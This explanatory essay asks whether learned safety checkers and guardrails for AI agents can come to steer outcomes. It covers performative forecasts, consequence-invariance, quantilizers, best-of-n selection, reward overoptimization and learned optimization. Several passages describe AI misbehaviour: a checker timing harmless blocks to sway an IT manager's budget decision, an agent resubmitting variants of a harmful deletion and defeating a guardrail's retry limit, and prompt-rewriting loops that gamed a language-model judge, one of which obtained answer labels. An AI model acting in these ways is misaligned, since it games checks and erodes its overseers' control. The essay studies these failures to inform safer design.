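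Kenton and colleagues also apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater somebody has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat goes on switching as before, so it isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by trial and error with rewards, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. A checker trained to save records over the year and then frozen could therefore fail to qualify as an agent and still block harmless commands in the week of a budget decision, because such blocks had helped save records in training.

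Freezing doesn't prevent adaptation within a single query either. If a frozen language model's input includes the information that the manager is about to switch it off, the model can respond to that, just as the mouse can respond to ice it knows about. A test for steering has to give the checker information about what its verdict will lead to, because the checker can't respond to consequences it has no information about.

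### Shuffling the futures

Bengio and colleagues wanted a mathematical condition for when a predictor has no preference about the outcome. The condition, consequence-invariance, is a property of the predictions.

The definition starts with the set of all possible complete histories of the world. The predictor's prior, its beliefs before it sees any data, gives a probability to every event in these histories. Each history contains past facts, including the training data and whatever caused them, and future facts, including the forecasts that the system will release. A shuffle rearranges the histories one for one. It may change the future in any history, but it must preserve the past and turn every event into one with the same prior probability. It thereby turns each question about the future into a corresponding question. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every allowed shuffle,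 it gives the same answer to each question and its counterpart.

For example, the IT manager will choose on Friday between two suppliers of backup tapes, Alder and Birch, and nothing in the predictor's information or assumptions distinguishes them. One shuffle exchanges each future in which Alder wins with the matching future in which Birch wins. It must also exchange the invoices, deliveries and tape failures, because otherwise it would pair ordinary futures with much less probable ones, such as those in which Alder wins but Birch sends the tapes. An invariant predictor must give each supplier the same probability of winning, and give a lost record the same probability under either supplier. It can't skew its risk estimates to make the manager choose Alder, because it would have to treat the two names differently, which the condition forbids.

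If Alder's tapes had failed more often in the past, the futures would not match in probability, and the condition would not allow this shuffle. The predictor could then forecast more losses under Alder, as it should. The condition stops the predictor from favouring one future over another when they are equally likely on the evidence, but it permits any difference in the forecasts that the evidence supports.

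Bengio and colleagues prove that their ideal, the exact result of updating the prior on the data, meets this condition. Updating uses only the prior probabilities and the data. The shuffle preserves the prior probabilities and can't change the data, which are already in the past, so the updated probabilities match as well.

### A walk that forecasts can push

Their main example is a random walk in which the forecasts have real power. A marker starts at zero on a line of whole numbers and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and the marker then moves right with exactly that probability, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. (The inequality printed in the paper appears to be reversed, since it would make a forecast of 70% produce a 30% chance, but the argument needs the version given here.)

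Every forecast between 25% and 75% is therefore accurate. A predictor could use this freedom to move the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the marker would reach +10 after 20 steps on average and then stay near it. An inspector who compared the forecasts with the marker's steps would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

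Consequence-invariance excludes this predictor by requiring forecasts to be symmetric between left and right. The shuffle flips every random bit that decides a step and replaces each published forecast with its complement, so 75% becomes 25%. Steps to the right become steps to the left, and a marker at +3 becomes a marker at −3. The prior treats the random bits as fair and all published forecasts as equally probable, so the mirrored futures are as probable as the originals. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step right from +3 the same probability as a step left from −3. Its forecasts of "right" at +3 and at −3 must then add up to 100%, and its forecast at zero must be 50%.

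| Marker's position | Predictor that pulls towards +10 | Predictor that pulls towards 0 | Predictor that pulls towards +10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Forecasts at −3 and +3 added together | 150% | 100% | 100% |
| Meets the condition | No | Yes | Yes |

If an invariant predictor pulls the marker towards +10 on one side of zero, it must pull equally hard towards −10 on the other, so it cannot bring the marker to +10 from everywhere on the line. But mirroring the line leaves zero in place, so a predictor that always pulls the marker back to zero is still invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against a pull towards a target it leaves in place.

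The remaining column of the table suggests why this might matter. If the harmful event were "the marker gets at least ten steps from where it started", the mirror would leave that event unchanged too. An invariant predictor could then cause the harm nearly every time by pushing the marker outwards in whichever direction it first moved.

More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the marker starts at a random position on a ring and moves around it. Rotating the ring is now an allowed shuffle, and it moves every position, including zero. An invariant predictor has to make the same forecast everywhere on the ring, so it can't drive the marker to any particular place.

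### What an invariant predictor can still do

Real harms are seldom as symmetrical as +10 and −10. For example, "the manager keeps the checker" and "the manager switches it off" probably have different prior probabilities, so no shuffle simply exchanges them. LawZero's model does contain many other shuffles, because it represents everything unpredictable about the future as fair random bits. A shuffle could exchange some of the futures in which the manager keeps the checker with an equally probable set of futures in which she doesn't. But the condition applies only if the predictor can be asked the shuffled question, and most such sets of futures can't be described in words. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence on expressible alternatives a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

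The condition also depends on the prior. The result about the random walk needs a prior that assigns equal probability to all published forecasts. If the prior instead made it certain that the published forecasts would pull the marker to +10, a predictor that made those forecasts would be accurate and would meet the condition. Bengio and colleagues accept that no definition satisfied by their ideal predictor could avoid this problem. Someone therefore has to examine a checker's prior before the condition offers much reassurance.

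A predictor that gives everything the same probability satisfies the invariance condition, because it treats all futures alike, but it is useless. A guardrail that relied on it would never find that allowing a command raised the risk of harm, so it would let every deletion through. A predictor can also violate the condition without having any preference. A poorly trained one might give Alder 52% and Birch 48%, and a network with random initial settings will almost certainly violate the condition somewhere. This is partly why LawZero imposes the condition on the training process and not on each predictor the process passes through.

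Outside tests can do little to certify that a predictor meets the condition. To prove a violation, a tester has to find a shuffle that preserves the prior and moves the relevant events, then show that the predictor answers the two questions differently. Failing to find a violation proves very little. The tester can't rely on the forecasts' track record either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while making forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. The predictor that pulls the marker to +10 is a simple example, since all its forecasts are exactly right.

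### Choosing between accurate forecasts

A predictor that only answers hypothetical questions leaves the newspaper with three accurate figures, and something has to choose one. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a powerful oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. Alternatively, they wrote, it should choose good forecasts over bad ones among those that are accurate. LawZero's researchers have since proposed a version of each approach.

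In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing a forecast without regard to its consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. For the bank, that is presumably 60%, the figure closest to even odds. The rule is not biased towards or against a run. If the newspaper instead printed the bank's chance of survival, the candidates would be 90%, 40% and 10%, and the rule would choose 40%, which is the same forecast. But by following the rule, the newspaper would create a 60% risk of a run when it could truthfully have printed 10%.

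No part of this system has a goal concerning the bank. It would print 60% whether a run would take up the depositors' afternoon or wipe out their savings. A critic might still say that the rule amounts to a preference for uncertain futures over settled ones, which is strange but has effects. Choosing among the three figures at random, with equal probability, would avoid even that preference, and the average risk of a run would be 53%.

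In July Bengio and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which the predictor estimates what each possible forecast would lead to, and separate code chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate, using explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, the code can select a forecast that gives a harmful event a lower probability. If the designers have defined a bank run as harmful, the code outputs 10%.

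This code steers the outcome, since it would choose another figure if 10% no longer led to a calm morning at the bank. The designers put that goal in the code, and the predictor needs no goal of its own. When the harm is as clear as a bank run, this seems better than the blind rule, because every candidate figure is an honest forecast and the choice has consequences whether or not the rule considers them.

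Whoever writes the criterion has a good deal of power. In the random walk, code with the criterion "keep the marker near +10" could keep it there without ever publishing a false forecast. An auditor who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would approve the code, so she also has to read the criterion and ask what else would count as success under it. The company can also reduce the number of such choices by showing the technicians only the checker's verdict on the archive, and not the 2% or 40%. The estimate could then no longer lead them to give up on the tape, although the verdict still might.

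Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Imagine a technician who makes a spare copy of a folder whenever the checker publishes a risk of at least 5%. The risk is 0.1% if she makes the copy and 8% if she doesn't. Any forecast below 5% is wrong because she won't make the copy and the risk will be 8%, and any forecast of 5% or more is wrong because she will make it and the risk will be 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues say that in such cases the code can release a forecast that is as close to accurate as possible. Here that is 4.9%, to the nearest tenth of a point, which misses by 3.1 points, whereas 5% misses by 4.9. The technician would see 4.9% and do nothing, leaving the risk at 8%.

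*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that forecasts of danger should prevent what they predict. Publishing 8% would prevent the loss here. A counterfactual oracle would also give that answer, because 8% is the risk if nobody reads the forecast. The designers could get the same result by programming the code to minimize the probability of a loss, but the code would then publish a figure it had already calculated to be false. They could instead label the figure "risk if nobody makes a copy", which would be accurate and enough to make the technician get a spare disk.

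## How much selection a fixed filter applies

The checker's blocks do affect the company's disks, and the claim that blocking makes the checker an optimizer rests on that effect. But anyone can use the agent's proposals and the checker's verdicts to calculate how much selection the checker applies, without knowing whether it has a goal.

Suppose for now that the agent draws every proposed command from the same pool, whatever happened to the last one. If a share *q* of the proposals passes, the filter applies −log₂ *q* bits of selection. A filter that passes half the proposals applies one bit, and one that passes a quarter applies two. Passing 90% applies 0.15 bits, and passing one in a thousand applies about 10. The backup lookup, which passes 9,800 of the file agent's 10,000 commands, applies 0.03 bits.

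The formula measures how much the filter changes the mix of commands. If the filter allows a fraction *q* of the commands the agent proposes, each allowed command's share of the commands that run is 1/*q* times its share of the commands proposed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of these factors. Here every factor is the same, so the average is log₂(1/*q*).

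The number of bits doesn't depend on which commands the filter blocks. A filter that blocked the 200 commands with the longest file names would apply exactly as much selection as the lookup, but it would protect hardly anything.

### Blocking the worst and admitting the best

Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. If a doorman turned away the shortest 1%, the average height inside would be 0.027 standard deviations above the average in the queue, or about 2 millimetres. If he admitted only the tallest 1%, it would be 2.67 standard deviations above, or nearly 19 centimetres. The shift in standard deviations is the curve's height at the cut-off divided by the share of men he admits. The curve's height is 0.0267 at both cut-offs, but the share is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

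The same arithmetic applies to any normally distributed score, such as an engineer's rating of how good each proposed command is.

| Share that passes | Selection in bits | Rise in the average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Best 99% | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Best 90% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Best 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Best 10% | 3.3 | 1.75 |
| Best 1% | 6.6 | 2.67 |
| Best 0.1% | 10 | 3.37 |

A safety checker usually has to work near the top of this table, because an agent would be of little use with half its commands blocked. Even there, it can do a lot of good. The lookup applies only 0.03 bits but prevents every deletion of a file without a backup, because the harm comes from 2% of the commands.

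A large total amount of selection shows that a filter has had a consistent effect, which doesn't require a goal. Over the 9,800 commands that run in a year, the bits add up to about 286. The unfiltered agent would have a chance of about 1 in 10^86 of proposing that many commands in a row without a risky deletion. But a builder's sieve, which has no goal, applies far more selection than that in an afternoon by letting sand through and holding back stones.

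A checker that applies little selection in total may still have a goal. The checker with the year-long objective might block the same 200 commands as the lookup, plus one harmless command because blocking it will persuade the IT manager to buy a server. The two would apply almost the same number of bits, although only the first is pursuing a goal.

### What the passed commands can cost

A bad filter can make the average command worse by blocking the harmless ones. There is a limit to how much worse, though, as long as no command has a negative cost. Let the cost of a command be the number of records lost if it runs. The average cost of all proposals is then

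*q* × (average cost of those that pass) + (1 − *q*) × (average cost of those blocked).

The second term can't be less than zero, so the average loss from proposals that pass is at most the original average divided by *q*. If the agent's proposals would lose an average of 0.1 records each, a filter that passes 98% of them can't raise the average above about 0.102, even if a saboteur wrote it. A saboteur whose filter passed only 1% could raise it to 10 by letting through only the most destructive commands.

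This is fairly strong reassurance about a permissive checker, since it holds whatever goals the checker has. But it covers only harm from the commands that run. It leaves out harm from the blocks, such as a payroll that fails because the disk is full, and anything a well-timed block leads the manager to do.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for agents on the same inequality. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains her "quantilizer", which ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent of some base distribution. The base might be the actions people would take, weighted by likelihood. An agent that maximized its winnings on the stock market might crash the market if nobody had told it not to. People rarely do anything that crashes a market, so a quantilizer with this base would rarely do so either. Picking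 from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as acting like the base, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this kind of guarantee.

A filter that passes only the top-rated tenth of an agent's proposals makes the agent and filter together a quantilizer, with the agent's proposals as the base distribution. Their combined behavior depends on what the filter rates. If it rates commands by the company's expected profit for the year, its standard contains a goal, and the pair pursues profit more effectively as *q*, the fraction passed, falls. If it rates commands only by how recently somebody backed up the files, it favors deletions of recently backed-up files but doesn't make the pair pursue anything more ambitious.

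MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the filter has the same weakness. If the harms of separate commands add up, the limit of 1/*q* still holds for the total, but it doesn't hold if the harm comes from a combination of commands. Six choices in a row from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times as common as it was in the base. For a year of the file agent's commands, even with choices from the top 98%, the corresponding factor is 10^86, which is too large to be reassuring. A filter that examines commands one at a time therefore needs a standard that accounts for what can still happen afterwards, as with the archive on the scratch drive.

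### Taking the best of *n*

Some systems use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the agent writes *n* proposals, the checker scores them, and the system runs the one with the highest score. The chosen proposal can't do more harm than all *n* combined, so its average harm is at most *n* times that of a proposal picked without the checker.

For years researchers gave the KL divergence of best-of-*n* as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For *n* = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. This is less than the 10 bits for a filter that admits one proposal in a thousand, because the best of 1,000 draws falls outside the top thousandth of the pool more than a third of the time.

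A counterexample to the old formula is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With 10 draws, the better output wins 99.9% of the time, so further draws add almost nothing. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 (one bit), while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

The same reasoning applies to a checker that returns only "pass" or "block". If a share *q* of the pool passes, an agent that draws from the pool until something gets through can't add more than −log₂ *q* bits of selection, however long it continues. This is because the checker doesn't distinguish among passes. For the backup lookup, the limit is 0.03 bits. The limit is much higher for a checker that returns a score, since each new draw may score higher than the last. A company that wants its checker to prevent bad commands without choosing the agent's plans therefore has a good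 reason to hide the scores from whatever picks the command.

### When the score stops tracking quality

A score only estimates quality, so the highest-scoring of many proposals will often be one that the checker has overrated, and these mistakes matter more as the number of proposals grows. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where Gao and colleagues studied reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges so that they could compare the score being optimized with the true one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the true reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines.

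*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives one form of the curve from that earlier work. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the true reward is

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 2 and β = 1, chosen only for illustration, the true reward peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats, or about 11 bits, and by 55 nats the whole gain is gone. A filter that blocks 2% of commands applies 0.02 nats, so if anything like this curve holds for it, it stays well within the range where more selection helps.

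Later work has found the same pattern in best-of-*n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the pattern occurs when *n* is large, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows true quality rising and then falling as *n* grows. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs.

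An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows that the results of selection depend heavily on the checker's accuracy. Two verifiers, one that had learned to judge programs and one that ran them, chose among up to 2,048 candidate programs. With a single candidate, both got a true reward of 0.079. With 2,048, the verifier that ran the programs reached 0.831. The score the learned verifier gave its choices kept rising as candidates were added, but their true reward peaked near 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. By the formula for best-of-*n*, choosing among 512 candidates applies at most 7.6 bits of selection.

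Both verifiers applied the same kind of selection pressure, and neither needed goals to do so. The learned verifier picked programs with whatever features it overrated. Over ten further rounds, the programs it chose got slightly worse, while the true reward of those chosen by a version corrected against real results roughly doubled, from 0.154 to 0.306.

The 7.6 bits are not a safe limit for other checkers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting one universal law to studies with different tasks, evaluators and measures.

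### An agent that tries again

All these limits assume the agent keeps drawing from the same pool. An agent determined to delete a contract that has no backup would stop submitting harmless commands and submit only versions of that deletion. Suppose a learned checker catches 99% of harmful commands, and each version has an independent 1% chance of slipping through. Then the agent has an even chance of getting at least one version through in 69 attempts, and a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) in 500.

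The checker is as strict at the 500th attempt as at the first, and the agent does all the searching. A thief who tries every number on a combination lock will find the right one. The lock directs his search in the sense that it determines which number is right, but it would open at the same number if the safe were empty. The checker's standard directs the agent's search in the same way.

In practice, a checker's mistakes are rarely independent. A deterministic checker gives the same verdict each time the agent submits the same command, but once the agent finds a kind of command that the checker misjudges, it can use that kind every time. If one kind in 1,000 gets through, an agent that tries them in random order needs about 500 attempts on average to find it. If each block also revealed which half of the remaining kinds contained it, 10 attempts would be enough. The information that comes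 with a block can therefore matter more than the error rate.

Many current designs return such information deliberately, because honest agents need it to correct their mistakes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a guardrail of this kind on agents that operate a desktop computer. When the guardrail blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The task ends after two failed retries. In the 45 test tasks, the user's request is innocent but the agent could take a harmful shortcut. In one, the agent must clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history that also contains entries the user will want to keep.

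| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after retries | n/a | 4.4% |

These percentages come from very few tasks. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A difference of two unsafe runs could easily be chance. Without the guardrail, the agent did worst on tasks where it might destructively overwrite or delete something, and all of the file agent's work is of this kind.

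The guardrail mostly failed to detect the danger. It judged single actions more accurately than the others tested, at 79.9%, but every guardrail did badly on actions from these risky tasks. The models are from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

OSGuard's agent wasn't trying to defeat the guardrail. An agent that was could get around the retry limit, because the count resets whenever an action passes. It could make 500 harmful attempts by following every two with a harmless action. A limit on blocked actions over the whole task would prevent this.

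Blocking only removes commands the agent has proposed, but an explanation can also lead the agent to propose a command that wasn't among its original proposals. The guardrail would be steering the agent if it worded its explanations to influence what the agent does next, but nothing in OSGuard's procedure rewards it for doing so.

Repeated attempts can defeat a checker even when nobody retrains the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production loops that kept rewriting prompts to get higher scores from a language-model judge. Some ended up copying the judge's phrasing, and one obtained answer labels from its environment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that exploiting the judge raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases to 100%, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. Deterministic checks brought the problem under control.

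Training an agent against the checker builds the search for high-scoring outputs into the agent. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers and measured the true reward with an exact one. With one flawed verifier, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier reported 0.940. Another, which checked only for the right decision word, gave every output full marks almost immediately, so the model could learn nothing more from it. But with a language-model judge the true reward rose to 0.865, so training against an imperfect checker doesn't always lower the true reward.

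The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training can tolerate some noise in the verifier, but that false passes generally do more damage than false blocks. This is presumably because a false pass rewards the agent for a mistake and leads it to repeat the mistake, whereas a false block only makes it lose one good idea.

### Agents that aim at approval

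In the mid-2010s the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, which estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur needs no goal of its own for the world, because any foresight comes from Hugh's ratings. Christiano thought such an agent would fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work, but it wouldn't pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants.

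Hugh's ratings must still reflect how much worse one mistake is than another, which is the same comparison that sets a checker's threshold. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action, even though a collapse would be much worse than a detour.

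An approval-directed agent applies best-of-*n* selection to every action open to it, so the danger depends on how many actions there are. If Arthur chooses among eight buttons, the ratings can apply at most three bits of selection beyond a random choice. If it can send any 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they can apply over 1,300 bits, and Hugh might rate one of those messages highly only because it confuses him. Christiano's answer was that Hugh should be more capable than the process that generates the options, and that both should become more capable together.

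Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people should give up on agents whose aim is a high score from a grader. He imagined a mother who can choose what her son will care about. If her son cares about working hard, he will try to do so, but if he cares about her judging that he works hard, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. He will get better at finding them as he becomes more capable. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand agents as intelligent as the ones it would face.

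He did not object to every use of a grader. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that seems best isn't looking for flaws in her own judgement. He also did not object to using scores as a training signal, which may shape what an agent cares about without making it care about the score.

Rohin Shah replied that the alternative carries a similar risk. The mother might try to make her son value hard work but instead make him value difficulty, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and fails them. Shah also thought a grader could have flaws, provided the agent can't find them. He and Turner disagree about how to build the agent, but in both accounts the agent does the searching, and neither argument requires the grader to want anything. For the company, Turner's argument is mainly a reason not to reward the file agent for getting its commands passed.

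### The classifier that plays chess

People who dispute whether using a checker's scores can turn it into an agent often use chess as their example. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and his co-authors contrasted a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained in the ordinary way, which does not. A critic objected that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. On this view, the classifier would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", with no change to the model.

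A defender of the distinction replied with a test much like the one Kenton and colleagues use for agency. To count as an agent, a system would have to change its answers if people responded to them differently, whereas answers chosen only for their truth would stay the same, leaving aside forecasts that affect what they predict.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built almost exactly this classifier in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to sort moves into 128 classes by that estimate. To play a game, they used the network to score each legal move and chose the move with the highest score. The system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on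 Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs, with no explicit search through future moves.

The critic was right that very little separates the classifier from a strong player. The difference is a rule that uses the classifier's scores to choose moves, without which no piece would move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. Always taking the top-scored one applies up to 4.9 bits of selection to each move, compared with choosing at random, or nearly 200 bits over a 40-move game. If the network only vetoed the worst of the 30, it would apply 0.05 bits to each move, and the player would be whoever chose among the other 29.

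The defender's test also gives a clear result. If the program were changed to play the lowest-scored move, the network would still give the same scores, and the program would play terribly. A player who wanted to win and knew about the change would give the best move the lowest score. But the network's only inputs are the position and a candidate move, so it has no information about the change. A checker built on a language model might have that information.

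The program's play is also odd for a system with the goal of winning. When many moves win, they all fall into the top class, so the program may switch between winning plans without completing any. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues found that it could draw or even lose a won game, so they let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all score above 99%. The program's ratings therefore include a little help from Stockfish, which uses search.

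Stockfish had already applied much more selection than that. The defender's one exception was that a model trained to imitate the outputs of a strongly goal-directed system might become an agent itself. Stockfish searches for moves that win, and the network learned from 15 billion of its evaluations. If the company trained its checker on the evaluations of a planner that minimized lost records over the year, the checker could likewise learn to reproduce the planner's well-timed blocks, even if it had no objective of its own.

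## What training can put into a learned checker

Developers can train a checker on a planner's evaluations, but also on other signals. Whether training gives a capable checker goals depends partly on whether the effects of its verdicts can improve its score.

### Four training signals

Suppose the company has records of 10,000 old commands, and its engineers have marked each one "safe" or "unsafe". In the simplest kind of training, the network judges one command at a time, and the training software adjusts the network to bring its answer closer to the engineers' mark. Its answers have no effects, because the commands ran or failed to run long ago. So this training signal can't favour a block on the grounds that it would lead to a new backup server.

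In reinforcement learning, the network tries out verdicts, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. What the reward depends on matters more than the method's association with agents. If the reward is 1 when a verdict matches the engineers' mark and 0 otherwise, the verdict's effects still have no influence on the reward.

That changes if training uses live commands. The company might wait to see whether a loss occurs and reward the checker for having forecast it. The checker could then be rewarded for a forecast that caused the loss, as when the technicians stopped looking after the tape. Or the company might add up the rewards for a whole day. A block at nine o'clock could then raise the total by changing what the agent proposes at ten. If enough blocks led the agent to submit only routine commands, which are easy to judge, the checker's accuracy would rise. Training could favour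 those blocks even though the company rewarded only correct verdicts.

Rewarding a checker for what happens after its verdict directly favours verdicts for their effects. If the checker earns a point for every record that still exists at the end of the quarter, training strengthens any verdicts that save records. These include harmless blocks in the week of a budget decision, if such weeks occur often enough in training for the checker to learn the pattern.

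The company could also train 12 versions on the engineers' marks, install each in a different branch office and keep the one whose office lost the fewest records. Each version would learn from marks that don't depend on its effects, but the company would then choose among the versions by their effects. Picking one of 12 applies at most 3.6 bits of selection, which is too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing but enough to favour a version that happens to block more in budget weeks. If the company made slightly altered copies of the winner and repeated the contest every quarter, it could apply up to 43 bits of selection in three years.

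Defenders of non-agentic AI argue more generally that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the reward depends more on outcomes, when developers measure those outcomes over a longer period, and when the feedback between the system and the world is tighter. At one extreme would be a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded based on a company's share price. At the other is a network that only has to match fixed labels. Reinforcement learning for language models usually falls between the two, because its tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world than those of the first system.

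Critics can accept this ordering for a fixed amount of computing power and still doubt it for a fixed level of ability. Agency helps solve hard problems, so a method that discourages it may need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power may bring agency back. One critic gave the extreme example of drawing a network's weights at random until one network happens to score well. This method gives up the step-by-step adjustment of ordinary training, but hardly anyone would think it safer. Nobody has worked out the net effect, and the critic thought it might take experiments to find out.

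The objection matters little for a checker with the fairly modest task of reviewing file commands, but it is serious for Bengio's plan because he wants a guardrail at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

### What an outer training loop changed

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that adding a step that selects among versions of a system can change what the system learns, even if the reward stays the same. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, if developers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

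Krueger and his co-authors built two very simple tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, and is scored by its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, the next A is always zero. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error but eliminates the next error on A. If A has a variance of 1, the learner lowers its average error by about 0.75 per step by making a prediction it has no evidence for.

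The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the training algorithm to consider only the immediate reward, so it should produce defectors.

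With ordinary training, the learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and the intervals were short, the learners often failed the tests by accepting a worse score now for a better one later.

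In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that switches to defecting does better than the cooperators for one step and worse on every step after that. The outer loop may copy it once but will tend to replace it soon afterwards. This selection happens outside the learner, which in this test is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The learner cannot hold a plan, but its behaviour still came to depend on later rewards because the outer loop kept the learners that did well.

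An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. They again counted only the present reward, but in 10 of 30 runs the learner came to cooperate most of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its average rewards can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting brings more reward after either move. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a particular memory and starting position; otherwise it always learned to defect. Still, rewarding a checker for one verdict at a time doesn't quite guarantee that later effects stay out of its training.

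The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and types of reader who liked what they saw visited more often. Twenty networks learned to predict clicks. When an outer loop selected the most accurate networks, accuracy rose faster, but the changes in what readers liked and in who visited also grew faster. Above 60% accuracy, networks from the outer loop changed the readership more than equally accurate networks trained without it. Below 60% they changed it less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect.

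One remedy is to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner invests benefits the next. This nearly eliminated the failures in the two simple tests, although learners in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time at the shortest interval. It did not help the news service. The company could try rotating its dozen checkers among the branch offices. A version whose blocks led to a new server would then have moved to another office before the server saved any records. But rotation would achieve little if one IT manager bought the servers for every office.

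These were tiny learners in situations built to reward cheating, so the results don't show how often a large model would do the same. Later research has mostly focused on recommenders. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training over long periods gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They want developers to estimate these shifts before deployment, using a model of users built from past data, and compare them with how preferences would have changed without the recommender. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) connects this criticism with the theory of self-affecting forecasts. That theory leaves out how a prediction becomes an action, so the paper compares different ways of choosing recommendations from the same kind of estimates.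 A checker's threshold is one way of turning an estimate into an action.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A large network, unlike a single number, is big enough to encode a plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective, even if its developers never intended it to. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would work. Most plants aren't optimizers either, since evolution selected their habits, but people are, because they also make plans of their own.

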